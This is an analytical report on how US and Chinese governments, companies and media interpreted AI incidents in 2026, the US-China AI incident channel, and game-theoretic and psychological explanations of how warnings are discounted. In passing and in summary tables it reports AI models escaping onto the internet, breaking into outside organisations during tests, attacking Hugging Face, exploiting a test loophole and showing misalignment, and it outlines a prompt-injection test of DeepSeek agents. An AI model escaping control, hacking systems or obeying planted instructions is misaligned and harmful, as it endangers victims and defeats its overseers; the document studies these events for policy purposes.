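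It is a weak sign, because Thorbecke's column includes no reply from Moonshot and doesn't explain what the loophole was, what the testers had told the model to do, or whether the model reached anything outside the test. People judged the American cases by those details. A model that was asked to look for gaps in a test has done its job when it finds one. Leaving the test and attacking a stranger would be much worse, and nothing in Thorbecke's account suggests that Kimi K3 did that.

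A Chinese official could also object that an American security firm gains from finding faults in a Chinese model. But Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so any laboratory in China or elsewhere can download it and repeat the test if Frontier Security publishes its method. Outsiders are much less able to check OpenAI's account of its unreleased model.

Evidence from Chinese developers is rarer and more valuable. The Korea Times also mentions a recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder and chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, which warns that the behaviour of agents can be "untrustworthy". This warning goes against DeepSeek's own interest, because the company is building this kind of product. However, "untrustworthy" could mean that agents deceive people, or only that they make mistakes and need supervision, which would be a routine engineering remark. The word alone is not enough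 to treat the paper as an admission of misalignment.

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's office for testing AI, compared several DeepSeek models with American ones. It planted malicious instructions in material that AI agents would read while working, to see whether the instructions would divert the agents from the user's task. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow the malicious instructions than agents based on leading American models. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

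These large differences suggest that DeepSeek had put much less work into safeguards. But the tests measured how easily a person can misuse a model, not whether the model will pursue its own goals, and the tested models are now more than a year old. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that American AI was ahead and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. That turned a useful safety finding into an advertisement for American products, and gave Chinese developers who might have learned from the tests an easy excuse to ignore them.

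### Whether Chinese models are advanced enough to be dangerous

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, offered a different explanation for the lack of alarm in China. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the "type of risk" that Americans were discussing. The Korea Times quoted him as saying that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could "also feel the risks", though he accepted that they needed a balance. Huawei makes AI chips, so it would profit if developers took his advice.

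His reasoning is less strange than it sounds. Amodei makes almost the same argument about the pause proposed in 2023, writing that studying the dangers of AI with the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Chinese developers are months behind American ones rather than years. If they trail by about six and a half months, their best models in the autumn of 2026 were roughly as capable as American models were in the spring. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real organisation's systems that January, and Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May. Models with equal test scores may still behave differently, and the 80,000 Hours estimate of the gap is an average over dozens of tests rather than a measure of hacking. Still, Chinese developers will probably face these risks even without speeding up. They could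 begin by running the kind of test that the American models failed.

They can also learn from American failures without repeating them, since OpenAI and Anthropic have published long accounts of what their agents did. To use these accounts, they have to believe the Americans are describing a real problem, which is harder after a week of reading that the warnings are a Cold War plot.

### What Chinese companies have not disclosed

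No Chinese developer has announced a breach like those of the American companies. This may be because Chinese models are less capable, or because their developers run fewer hacking tests, have not searched their records, or found something and kept quiet. The absence of an announcement proves little, since Google stayed silent for seven weeks even with American journalists asking it questions.

OpenAI and Anthropic run their models on computers they control, so they have records to search. But when someone downloads a Chinese open-weight model and runs it privately, the developer has no record of what it does. Even an honest Chinese company might not know that its model had attacked somebody, and the victim would have at least as much trouble as Hugging Face did identifying the model responsible.

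China has so many AI developers and users that some incidents are likely. It has nearly 1,000 large language models, and its companies are investing heavily in agents, which even people there with no technical background have been keen to try. Thorbecke thinks Chinese agents will eventually do something alarming in public. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues that many Westerners also underestimate China's progress in using AI to improve AI, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it.

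Outsiders could answer part of the question now by putting Kimi K3 and other downloadable Chinese models through the tests that caught Claude and Gemini, using only simulated targets. If they published the method, Chinese laboratories could check the results. The tests would show how the models behave when someone leaves a connection open, but not what has already happened inside Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba, or what their unreleased models can do. That information would have to come from the companies, or from the Chinese government if it made them report it and then shared what it learned.

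## A false AI report about a Chinese ship, and the US-China incident channel

In late September 2026, President Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would alert each other to serious AI incidents. A week earlier, CNN had reported that a chatbot's mistake nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. Alerts might help in a case like this, but the two governments haven't said whether their agreement would cover one.

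### The ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the American military in the spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarises how the mistake happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined it with public information and secret intercepts, and wrongly concluded that the cargo was for nuclear weapons. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format for intelligence reports, which military decision-makers were used to trusting, and circulated it.

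Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report, learned that AI had helped produce it, and found the mistake. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

This account rests entirely on unnamed sources. Four people told CNN that the military had moved to intercept the ship, but only two described armed personnel preparing to board, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. One source called the intelligence "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. Other outlets relied on CNN's reporting, so their articles do not independently confirm the story.

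The Pentagon did not respond to CNN. An unnamed Defense Department official later told The Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operations and is committed to verifying its intelligence rigorously (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*). An official would probably say this whether the story was true or false. The story has four sources and is probably true in outline, but "almost started a war" is one person's opinion. Boarding the ship would very likely have caused a diplomatic crisis, but it is much less certain that China would have fought over it.

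In the ship case, the chatbot hallucinated, meaning it produced a false statement that sounded credible, and people relied on its answer without checking it. This was not misalignment, because the chatbot was not pursuing a goal of its own, or misuse, because the analyst meant no harm. CNN contrasted this unchecked reliance with the fear of AI going out of control that technology executives had been expressing that month.

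The incident still revealed a danger of AI while there was time to act. CNN's sources said that similar mistakes had happened before, and that the military has no single set of rules for checking AI-generated information before acting on it. The use of AI is spreading quickly. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to give about 3 million military and civilian staff access to AI tools. Some veteran intelligence officials worried that younger analysts, who have grown used to these tools, might trust them too readily.

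Fear of falling behind China is one reason for the hurry, so rivalry may have made the mistake more likely as well as more dangerous. The Daily Beast's headline blamed Hegseth's strategy. This is plausible, but no published detail connects the analyst's chatbot to it, and intelligence officers were making mistakes under pressure long before the strategy existed.

### How the Global Times used the story

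The Global Times covered the story on 20 September. A week earlier, it had called Dario Amodei's plan to slow down AI a Cold War playbook. This time it had a much stronger case, because an American mistake had endangered a Chinese ship and the people saying so were American.

Feng (2026) quoted two Chinese specialists in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*. Shen Yi of Fudan University said that AI appeals to the American military because it speeds up decisions, but that putting speed before verification is risky. Tian Feng, formerly of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, said that intelligence officers must keep checking information against several sources. CNN's sources had made much the same criticism.

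Shen mainly argued that the two countries should cooperate on mechanisms to stop a technical failure from growing into a security crisis. He said this would not require either country to share core algorithms, military models or sensitive data.

The article appeared at a convenient time, because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was meeting Chinese officials that weekend and the incident channel was one of his main subjects. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. A story about an American AI error was a good argument for the agreement both sides were about to reach, and it let China appear more responsible than the United States.

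The article weaponized the incident a little by making the American military look careless. But the criticism supported a proposal that would also bind China, so in this case it did not hinder a shared response. It was also easier for the Global Times to be generous because nobody had boarded the ship. If armed Americans had searched it and found ordinary cargo, the newspaper would probably have written much less about cooperation.

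The article did not mention China's own armed forces. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that they have also tried to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries. A Chinese analyst could make the same mistake about an American ship, and a Chinese state newspaper would be very unlikely to report it. Shen's mechanisms would be just as useful in that case, which is a good reason to take his proposal seriously whatever the newspaper's motives were.

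### What the September agreement says

The White House announced the agreement late on 25 September, in a fact sheet on Xi's visit to Washington. The agreement included a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

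The governments use different names for the talks. According to the White House, the two leaders agreed to say "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence", and set up the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". China's Foreign Ministry called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

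The difference mostly reflects Trump's preference for his own term, but it could cause trouble. The American announcement refers to a channel for "SI incidents". Trump's officials use SI for AI in general, but a chatbot that misreads a cargo manifest is not superintelligent in the usual sense. Two officials who accepted the agreement in good faith could disagree about whether it covered the ship case.

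American officials were also careful to limit the agreement. At the pre-summit talks, they had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote afterwards that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump said at the time of the summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

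Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. But he warned against illusions, because the two countries' interests would not always coincide, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes notes that China's public summary mentioned neither testing nor human authority over decisions. These topics may therefore be American hopes for the talks rather than an agreed agenda.

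### The understanding in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Two Chinese ministries objected, and one threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the presidents were still friendly in public but announced no major breakthrough, and that the Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI.

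Bessent then told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed, more specifically, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that SI makes and that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous ...", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). According to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes this agreement.

The Chinese account is vaguer. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should work together to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. It presents this as Xi's statement rather than a joint agreement, and doesn't mention military decisions. The two accounts are compatible, but only Bessent's describes a commitment that either country could break. Since nobody wrote that commitment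 down, each government can later describe it in whatever way suits its interests.

A written version of Bessent's rule might not have helped with the ship. A human analyst asked the question, human commanders prepared the operation, and human crews were in the air. The AI made no military decision. Everybody involved could have followed the rule and still boarded the wrong ship, because the people in charge believed something false. They avoided that mistake because somebody checked where the report had come from.

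Experts from the Brookings Institution and several Chinese universities have tried to be more exact in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings runs with Tsinghua University. According to BOL News, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants the two governments to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control". Without one, both could claim that people were in control while giving their machines very different amounts of autonomy. The ship case suggests that a good definition would also require the person in control to know which information came from AI and whether anyone had checked it.

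It is unclear whether the dialogue due by November took place. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance it, so the governments may count that meeting as the exchange they promised. As of 17 November, they had announced no separate date. By late November, there was no public confirmation of a separate session, or of either country sending an alert. The lack of confirmation is weak evidence about whether the channel is in use, since a government that received an alert might well keep it secret. The channel may also not have been ready, because Bessent was still describing it as something the two countries were setting up.

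### What the channel still lacks

The published terms don't define a serious incident. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure in the other for an attack. In an example from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue's proposals, a defensive AI system responds automatically to suspicious activity on a network. The other country takes the response for a deliberate attack and retaliates before officials on either side have worked out what happened. If the system had interfered with nuclear command networks, officials might have only minutes to work it out.

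It is also unclear who would answer the line. Bessent's Treasury Department led the talks about it, but a warning about a mistaken boarding would have to come from the Pentagon, and a warning about an escaped agent would have to start with a company. The White House, the State Department and the Pentagon share responsibility for AI and national security. China deals with much of its military AI through its arms-control officials.

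The US and Chinese militaries already hold their own talks about encounters at sea and in the air. They met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, while the presidents were in Shenzhen, and reviewed how well each side had followed the rules for such encounters, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). These talks would be a natural place to discuss a mistaken boarding, but only after it happened. For a crisis in progress, Jiang proposed a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents, partly because experts doubt that the existing military line would work fast enough.

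On Jiang's hotline, officials could say whether an unexpected operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last option is particularly useful because a government rarely knows within minutes what its own systems have done, though it can say at once that it is investigating and did not order an attack. But a government that had ordered an attack would say the same, so the side receiving the message would want something it could check, such as technical traces of the faulty system. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested that the two countries start by exchanging technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, which would at least give their specialists some practice in judging each other's evidence.

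Even a well-designed line helps only if governments are willing to use it. Reporting a failure is embarrassing, can show a rival what a system can do, and can lead to coverage in the rival's press. A government will probably accept these drawbacks when it expects the other side to notice the incident anyway and suspect something worse. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents was easier to accept because foreign detectors would pick up the fallout whether or not a government reported it.

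The channel is therefore likely to work best for incidents that visibly cross from one country into the other, where a government that stayed silent could look guilty. That would make it worth having, because preventing a mistaken retaliation is most urgent. The two governments are much less likely to use it to tell each other that one of their country's unreleased models has deceived its testers.

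### Which incidents of 2026 would have triggered an alert?

Suppose the two governments agreed that each must alert the other when an AI system run by its companies or agencies gets into computers in the other country without permission, or nearly leads to the use of force against that country. Like the nuclear convention, this threshold would cover only dangers that cross a border.

A wider threshold would also include every case in which an AI system breaks into an outside organisation without a person telling it to, wherever the victim is. The table applies both thresholds to the year's main incidents, based on public information.

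| Incident | Narrow threshold | Wider threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of Mexican government agencies, to February | No, the victims were Mexican | No, a person directed the attack |
| Mythos Preview's escape onto the internet, disclosed in April | No | No, it is not known to have broken into an outside organisation |
| Chinese ship, spring | Yes | Yes |
| Break-ins by Anthropic's, Google's and Meta's models during tests | Only if a victim was in China | Yes |
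| OpenAI model in the Australian Medicare portal, June | No | Yes |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, July | No, unless they also reached computers in China | Yes |
| Kimi K3's use of a loophole in a test | No | No, it is not known to have left the test |

Only the ship incident clearly meets the narrow threshold. It involved the least impressive AI in the table, and the government responsible won't confirm that it happened. The Americans stopped before reaching the ship, so they had little reason to tell Beijing how close they had come. If they had boarded it, they would have had a strong reason to explain quickly that it was a mistake. The threshold would therefore be easiest to enforce after harm had begun, although a report of the near miss would have been more useful as a warning.

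The wider threshold would cover most of the incidents that alarmed people in the summer, but a government can only pass on what it knows. OpenAI took about a month to tell even Australia about the Medicare intrusion. It admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach soon after finding the evidence, so an alert could have given Beijing little extra time. An alert system between governments would need a rule that companies quickly report incidents to their own government, and Australia is planning such a rule.

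The wider threshold also has a political problem. Google told the American authorities about Gemini's break-ins but did not tell the public until September. If the government had known before then and had applied the wider threshold, Beijing could have learned of the break-ins before American voters did. Members of Congress would probably have found that hard to forgive, and Kratsios could have called it a step toward the global governance he had warned against. Both governments will probably prefer a narrow threshold, at least at first.

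Neither version covers deliberate attacks. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 reached computers in other countries, but if Anthropic was right about the culprit, an alert would have required China to report its own spies, which no state will do. The thresholds also miss Mythos Preview's escape, which may have been stronger evidence of future dangers than a guessed password was. A threshold based on damage is easy to apply, but it leaves out warnings that come before any damage.

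### Reducing risk without a deal

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace has proposed a less demanding approach, which he calls "AI safety in parallel". Graham Webster of Stanford University outlined it in the July interview with Hendrix, though he had only heard Sheehan's arguments and hadn't yet read the finished commentary. Webster said the two governments will find it very hard to trust each other enough for a real deal, but each government, along with its companies and researchers, can still take steps that reduce the danger. Unofficial talks between experts and contact between laboratories can help.

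This approach suits the ship case well because the United States lacked a rule that somebody must check an AI-generated finding against its sources before armed forces act on it. It can adopt such a rule without asking China for anything, and would benefit even if China did nothing, because its forces would act on fewer false reports of weapons. Chinese ships would be safer too. The Chinese military could adopt the same rule for its own reasons.

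Other kinds of safety work need no treaty either. American researchers recently used AI to find a security weakness in WeChat, the messaging app that more than 800 million people in China use, according to BOL News. Researchers who find such a flaw can just tell the company. Some people in China would also welcome more safety work. Leia Wang, a scholar at Carnegie, says many Chinese technology companies support stronger regulation, and cites a respected AI laboratory in Shanghai as an example of Chinese safety work.

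Parallel safety works when a safeguard is worth having whatever the rival does, but it works badly when the safeguard slows a side down and both sides think speed decides who wins. The Pentagon is adopting AI quickly partly because it fears that China will get ahead. An officer who believes that Chinese commanders act on AI reports at once will be tempted to skip a check that takes an hour. He can't see whether they have a similar check, and parallel safety includes no promise that they do. The problem is much worse for a slowdown in training frontier models, where the delay is months.

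Some of the Brookings–Tsinghua proposals fall between these cases. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on another country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Each government has good reason to adopt this rule even if the other does not, since no leader wants software to start a nuclear war. But the rule would reassure the other government only if it believed the rule was being followed, and that requires some kind of contact between them. Neither government has formally adopted any of the proposals.

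Liao told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war. He wants people to do "this homework before paying a terrible price". The ship case provides such a scenario. Officials and officers from both countries could work through a fictional version, so the Pentagon would not have to admit that anything like it had happened. They could start from the moment the boarding party finds ordinary cargo and decide who would call whom, what the caller would say, and what the other side would need to see before believing the caller.

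## What the cases share and what explains the differences

The owner of a failed system rarely denied that an incident had happened. More often, it acknowledged the incident but blamed something other than its own system or management. In the table, "owner" means the state or company responsible for the system, and "outsiders" includes critics and governments as well as direct rivals.

| Case | Whose system | Who revealed it | How the owner read it | How outsiders read it | What followed |
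|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Soviet military | A newspaper in Frankfurt, then the US government | Infected meat, and an American smear | A weapons accident, said Washington; some Western scientists doubted it | No joint response; Russia's president admitted the cause in 1992 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Soviet power industry | Swedish detectors | Operators' mistakes, and Western lies | Proof of Soviet secrecy, and a danger to neighbours | Two treaties within five months |
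| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | Anthropic | Anthropic | A reason to use AI for defence | Advertising, said critics; a smear, said China | Banned accounts and a congressional hearing |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Too good at hacking for general release | Some suspected hype, but companies fixed their software | Restricted access |
| Fable 5 jailbreak, June 2026 | Anthropic | Amazon | Minor, and possible with other models | A national security risk, said the US government | A shutdown of over two weeks |
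| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face | Unprecedented; later, a warning it should have caught sooner | Loss of control, bad management or too many safeguards | An outside investigation and partial pauses in training |
| Break-ins during Irregular's tests, 2026 | Anthropic, Meta, Google | Anthropic itself; journalists for the other two | A testing error; Anthropic later found misalignment | Some reporters criticised vague or late disclosure | Anthropic halted hacking tests and invited METR |
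| Medicare portal, June 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI told Australia, whose prime minister told the public | An error, reported too late | A minor breach but a serious delay | Plans for an Australian law |
| Chinese ship, spring 2026 | US military | Unnamed sources, through CNN | No comment on the incident | A reason to cooperate, said a Chinese state newspaper | Officials called off the boarding |
| Kimi K3, 2026 | Moonshot AI | An American security firm | No known reply | A sign that Chinese models carry the same risk | No known action |

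In each case, better evidence showed that the Soviet government, OpenAI or Anthropic was more to blame than its first account had suggested. Few of the responses made anyone give up much of a lead over a rival. The Chernobyl treaties left every reactor running, and OpenAI's pause in August lasted two weeks.

The ten cases in the table are too few for statistical analysis, and they leave out any incident that was kept hidden. But they are enough to test three explanations of why rivals respond differently: people distrust sources that have a stake in the matter, people interpret evidence to favor their own side, and rivals gain from pressing ahead even when they believe the warning.

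### How much a distrusted warning should count

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, can show how much to discount a warning because of its source. The weight a warning deserves depends on how much more likely it is if the danger is real than if it is not.

Suppose a reader thinks one new model in five is seriously dangerous. A neutral source would warn about 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones. Out of 100 models, it would warn about 16 of the 20 dangerous ones and 16 of the 80 harmless ones. Half of its warnings would be correct, so a warning should raise the reader's estimate that a model is dangerous from 20% to 50%.

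Now suppose the warning comes from a company that the reader thinks would issue one 75% of the time whatever it found, and would otherwise behave like the neutral source. It would warn about a dangerous model with probability 0.95 and about a harmless one with probability 0.80. Among 100 models, 20 of them dangerous, it would give 19 correct warnings and 64 false ones, so a warning should raise the reader's belief that a model is dangerous only from 20% to about 23%.

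A statement against interest, meaning one that harms its author, is rarer than a neutral warning but much stronger evidence. A company might make a damaging admission for 40% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones. Among 20 dangerous models and 80 harmless ones, that would give 8 correct admissions and 4 false ones, so an admission would raise the reader's belief that a model is dangerous to about 67%.

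The numbers are invented, but the reasoning explains much of the disagreement over warnings. Two people can hear the same warning and end up at 50% and 23% without either making a mistake, because they disagree about how far to trust the source. Repeating the warning doesn't help much. Even if each new alarm from the distrusted company counted as fresh evidence, which is generous, the company would need nine of them to raise the reader's estimate past 50%. One alarm followed by one neutral test would raise it to 54%. This is roughly what happened with Anthropic's warnings about hacking, which persuaded few sceptics until a British government institute tested Mythos Preview.

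Readers also disagree about which statements go against the speaker's interest, so one reader could treat Anthropic's September retraction of its first account of the break-ins as strong evidence while another gives it almost no weight.

The 75% in the example was only the reader's guess. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what happens when both sides know their interests differ and behave accordingly. In their model, a well-informed sender reports to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. The sender can't credibly report exactly what it knows. At best it can say which of several ranges the truth falls in, and it can convey more when the two sides' interests are closer.

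*Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024), written for students at MIT, includes a simple model that shows why a government can't rely on exact figures from a company that wants a stronger response than it does. The danger is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The government wants a response that matches the danger, and the company always wants one that is 0.1 stronger. If the government believed exact figures, a company that found a danger of 0.4 would report 0.5, and the government would soon stop believing its figures.

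But the company can still credibly say whether the danger is above or below 0.3. The government then responds at the middle of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. A company that finds a danger of exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so no company on either side of 0.3 gains by lying. If the company wants a response at least 0.25 above the danger, even this claim is not credible, and the government learns nothing from what the company says.

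Yann LeCun and David Sacks wrote as if Anthropic were in that last position, while the company's defenders think its bias is small. Nobody has measured the bias, so the theory can't settle who is right. But it suggests that a vague warning isn't necessarily dishonest, because a rough "high" or "low" may be all that a company with a known interest can get people to believe.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a scale that runs from talk of this kind, in which the speaker can lie without penalty, to information that its owner can withhold but can't fake. A company's blog post about its own model is close to the first end, and a log that outside investigators can read is much closer to the second. Once people know that a log exists, they can also learn something from a company's decision to withhold it. OpenAI answered a congressman's questions without releasing its logs, which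 is mild evidence that the logs are unflattering, although it may have withheld them because they contain private or dangerous information.

The obvious remedy is more neutral sources, and the United States has few. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, note that no federal rule specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous abilities to the government. The US government's main centre for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for the British institute, even though American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one.

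Source discounting fits Sverdlovsk and the espionage report well, because one interested party held most of the evidence in each case. It fits September 2026 poorly, because by the time President Trump called the danger a hoax, the victim had described the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had admitted it, and outside investigators had examined the transcripts. Even someone suspicious of all three sources should have become more worried.

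### Partisan reasoning

Perhaps people judge a warning by which side it helps. The best-known evidence is *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), in which Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and three colleagues showed 1,111 Americans a small table of invented results. Some had to say whether a skin cream had cured a rash, and others whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns had reduced crime.

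The arithmetic was harder than it looked. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives a similar example. In it, crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. Someone in a hurry compares 223 with 107 and concludes that gun control increases crime. But crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of those without it, so the correct answer in this example is that gun control reduces crime.

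In the handgun version, Kahan and his colleagues found that people got the answer right more often when it suited their politics. The difference was about 25 percentage points among people who were bad with numbers and about 45 points among those who were good with them. The researchers concluded that people who are good with numbers check the sums mainly when they dislike the easy answer.

Later studies have cast doubt on this second finding. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) failed to reproduce it. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (2019), Connor, Sullivan and colleagues tested 746 Western Europeans on immigration and found the political bias, but no sign that it was stronger among the highly numerate. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023), Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand tested a large representative sample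 of Americans on five contentious issues and found that numerate people were more accurate whichever side the answer favoured.

The evidence for the simpler bias is stronger, though the bias doesn't always appear. Stagnaro and colleagues still found that people were more accurate when the result suited their politics, even after adjusting for their prior beliefs. That adjustment matters because it is sensible to doubt a surprising result. But *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* found no meaningful difference between Democrats and Republicans among 1,114 people given similar problems about masks, vaccines and lockdowns. Neither side seems especially prone to the bias. A 2022 study, which Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues later re-examined, found "little evidence" of a difference between liberals and conservatives.

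In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), Charles Taber and Milton Lodge asked fewer than 300 American students to judge arguments about gun control and affirmative action. Students rated arguments on their own side as stronger and spent longer arguing against the others. When they could choose what to read, they preferred sources that agreed with them. Some ended up with more extreme views. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock (2020) cast doubt on that last result with three much larger experiments, in which people's views generally moved a little toward the evidence, even when they disliked it.

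Party leaders can move opinion too. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope used policies on which Trump had taken both sides at different times. Republicans who heard that he backed the liberal version became more likely to support it. However, Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand (2023) tested 4,531 Americans on 24 policies and found that hearing Trump's or Joe Biden's position did not make people noticeably less receptive to arguments against it. People responded to both, though often more to the leader's position than to the argument.

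So Trump's posts could have shifted Republican opinion on AI, and a good argument could have shifted it back. But surveys suggest that the parties were already diverging on the danger before he posted. In an earlier survey by Clearer Thinking, political alignment had no significant effect on how worried people were about AI overall. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. The latest figures are 61% and 44%, so the gap comes almost entirely from liberals growing more worried. YouGov had published these figures by 15 September 2026, the day after Trump's angriest posts, so the posts can hardly explain the gap.

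Within a week of the posts, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The gap is wide, but the question was different, so the result doesn't show that the gap was growing.

Parties have disagreed for longer about regulation. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that Republican local officials were less supportive of government regulation of AI in 2022 and 2023, and that the launch of ChatGPT made no visible difference. Supporters of the Greens in Germany and the Democrats in the United States were more in favor than others of moderating what AI produces. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) calls this pattern "consistent with party cues", but it is also consistent with people choosing parties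 that already share their views.

Partisanship therefore explains some of the American dispute, including the talk-show comparisons with climate change. It doesn't explain why Republican attorneys general sent OpenAI the harshest letter about the breach, or why Google and Anthropic, which belong to no party, treated similar incidents so differently. Loyalty to a country or an employer might bias people similarly, but these experiments did not test that.

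In a poll taken for Politico from 13 to 15 September, 72% of people who had voted for the left in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, as did 61% of those who had voted for the right. Only 58% of the left's voters and 44% of the right's wanted a pause in development (The Blaze, *Poll*, 2026). Many people on both sides must therefore have seen a serious danger without wanting a pause. Respondents also disagreed about whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries (Goddard, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, 2026).

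### Why a state might race toward a danger it believes in

A simple game shows how this can be rational. Two states each choose whether to pause AI development or race. A state that races alone gains 10 from its lead, and the other loses 10. If either races, a catastrophe occurs with probability p, and each state loses 100 from it. The table gives one state's expected result.

| | The other state pauses | The other state races |
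|---|---|---|
| **It pauses** | 0 | −10 − 100p |
| **It races** | 10 − 100p | −100p |

When the other state races, racing is always better by 10, because pausing gives up the lead without removing the danger. When the other state pauses, racing is better only if 10 is more than 100p, which means p is below 0.1.

Below that level, each state should therefore race no matter what it expects the other to do, although both would do better if both paused. At p = 0.05, for example, each state loses 5 if both race and nothing if both pause. Persuading either state that p is 0.05 rather than zero would not change its decision to race.

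Above p = 0.1, pausing becomes the best reply to a pause, so each state's choice depends on whether it trusts the other to pause. At p = 0.2, a state that pauses gets 0 if the other also pauses and −30 if the other races. A state that races gets −10 if the other pauses and −20 if the other also races. If q is the probability it assigns to the other pausing, pausing is better when q is above 0.5. In general, q must exceed 0.1/p.

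This connects the game to source discounting. Suppose "serious danger" means a 40% chance of catastrophe if anyone races, and otherwise there is no chance of one. The three sources in the earlier example then lead to different choices.

| Source of the warning | Belief in serious danger | p | How likely the rival must be to pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company that readers distrust | 23% | 0.09 | Even certainty is not enough |
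| A neutral source | 50% | 0.20 | More than 50% |
| A statement against interest | 67% | 0.27 | More than 37.5% |

A state that distrusts the source of a warning should race even if it is sure its rival will pause. If it trusts the source, it might pause, but it also has to consider how its rival interpreted the warning.

Public dismissal therefore does harm even when the speaker privately believes the warning. Suppose that American and Chinese leaders both privately put p at 0.2. When an American president calls the danger a hoax, Chinese leaders have less reason to expect an American pause. If their estimate of its probability falls below 50%, they should race, and so should the Americans once they foresee this. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's use of the word "fear-mongering" could have the same effect on Americans.

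A promise to pause doesn't easily repair the damage. At p = 0.2, a state that secretly plans to race still wants its rival to pause, because it then expects to lose 10 instead of 20. An honest state also wants its rival to pause, so both would make the same promise and the rival learns nothing from it. Wolitzky gives this as a standard case in which talk is useless, because the sender wants the same response whatever the truth is.

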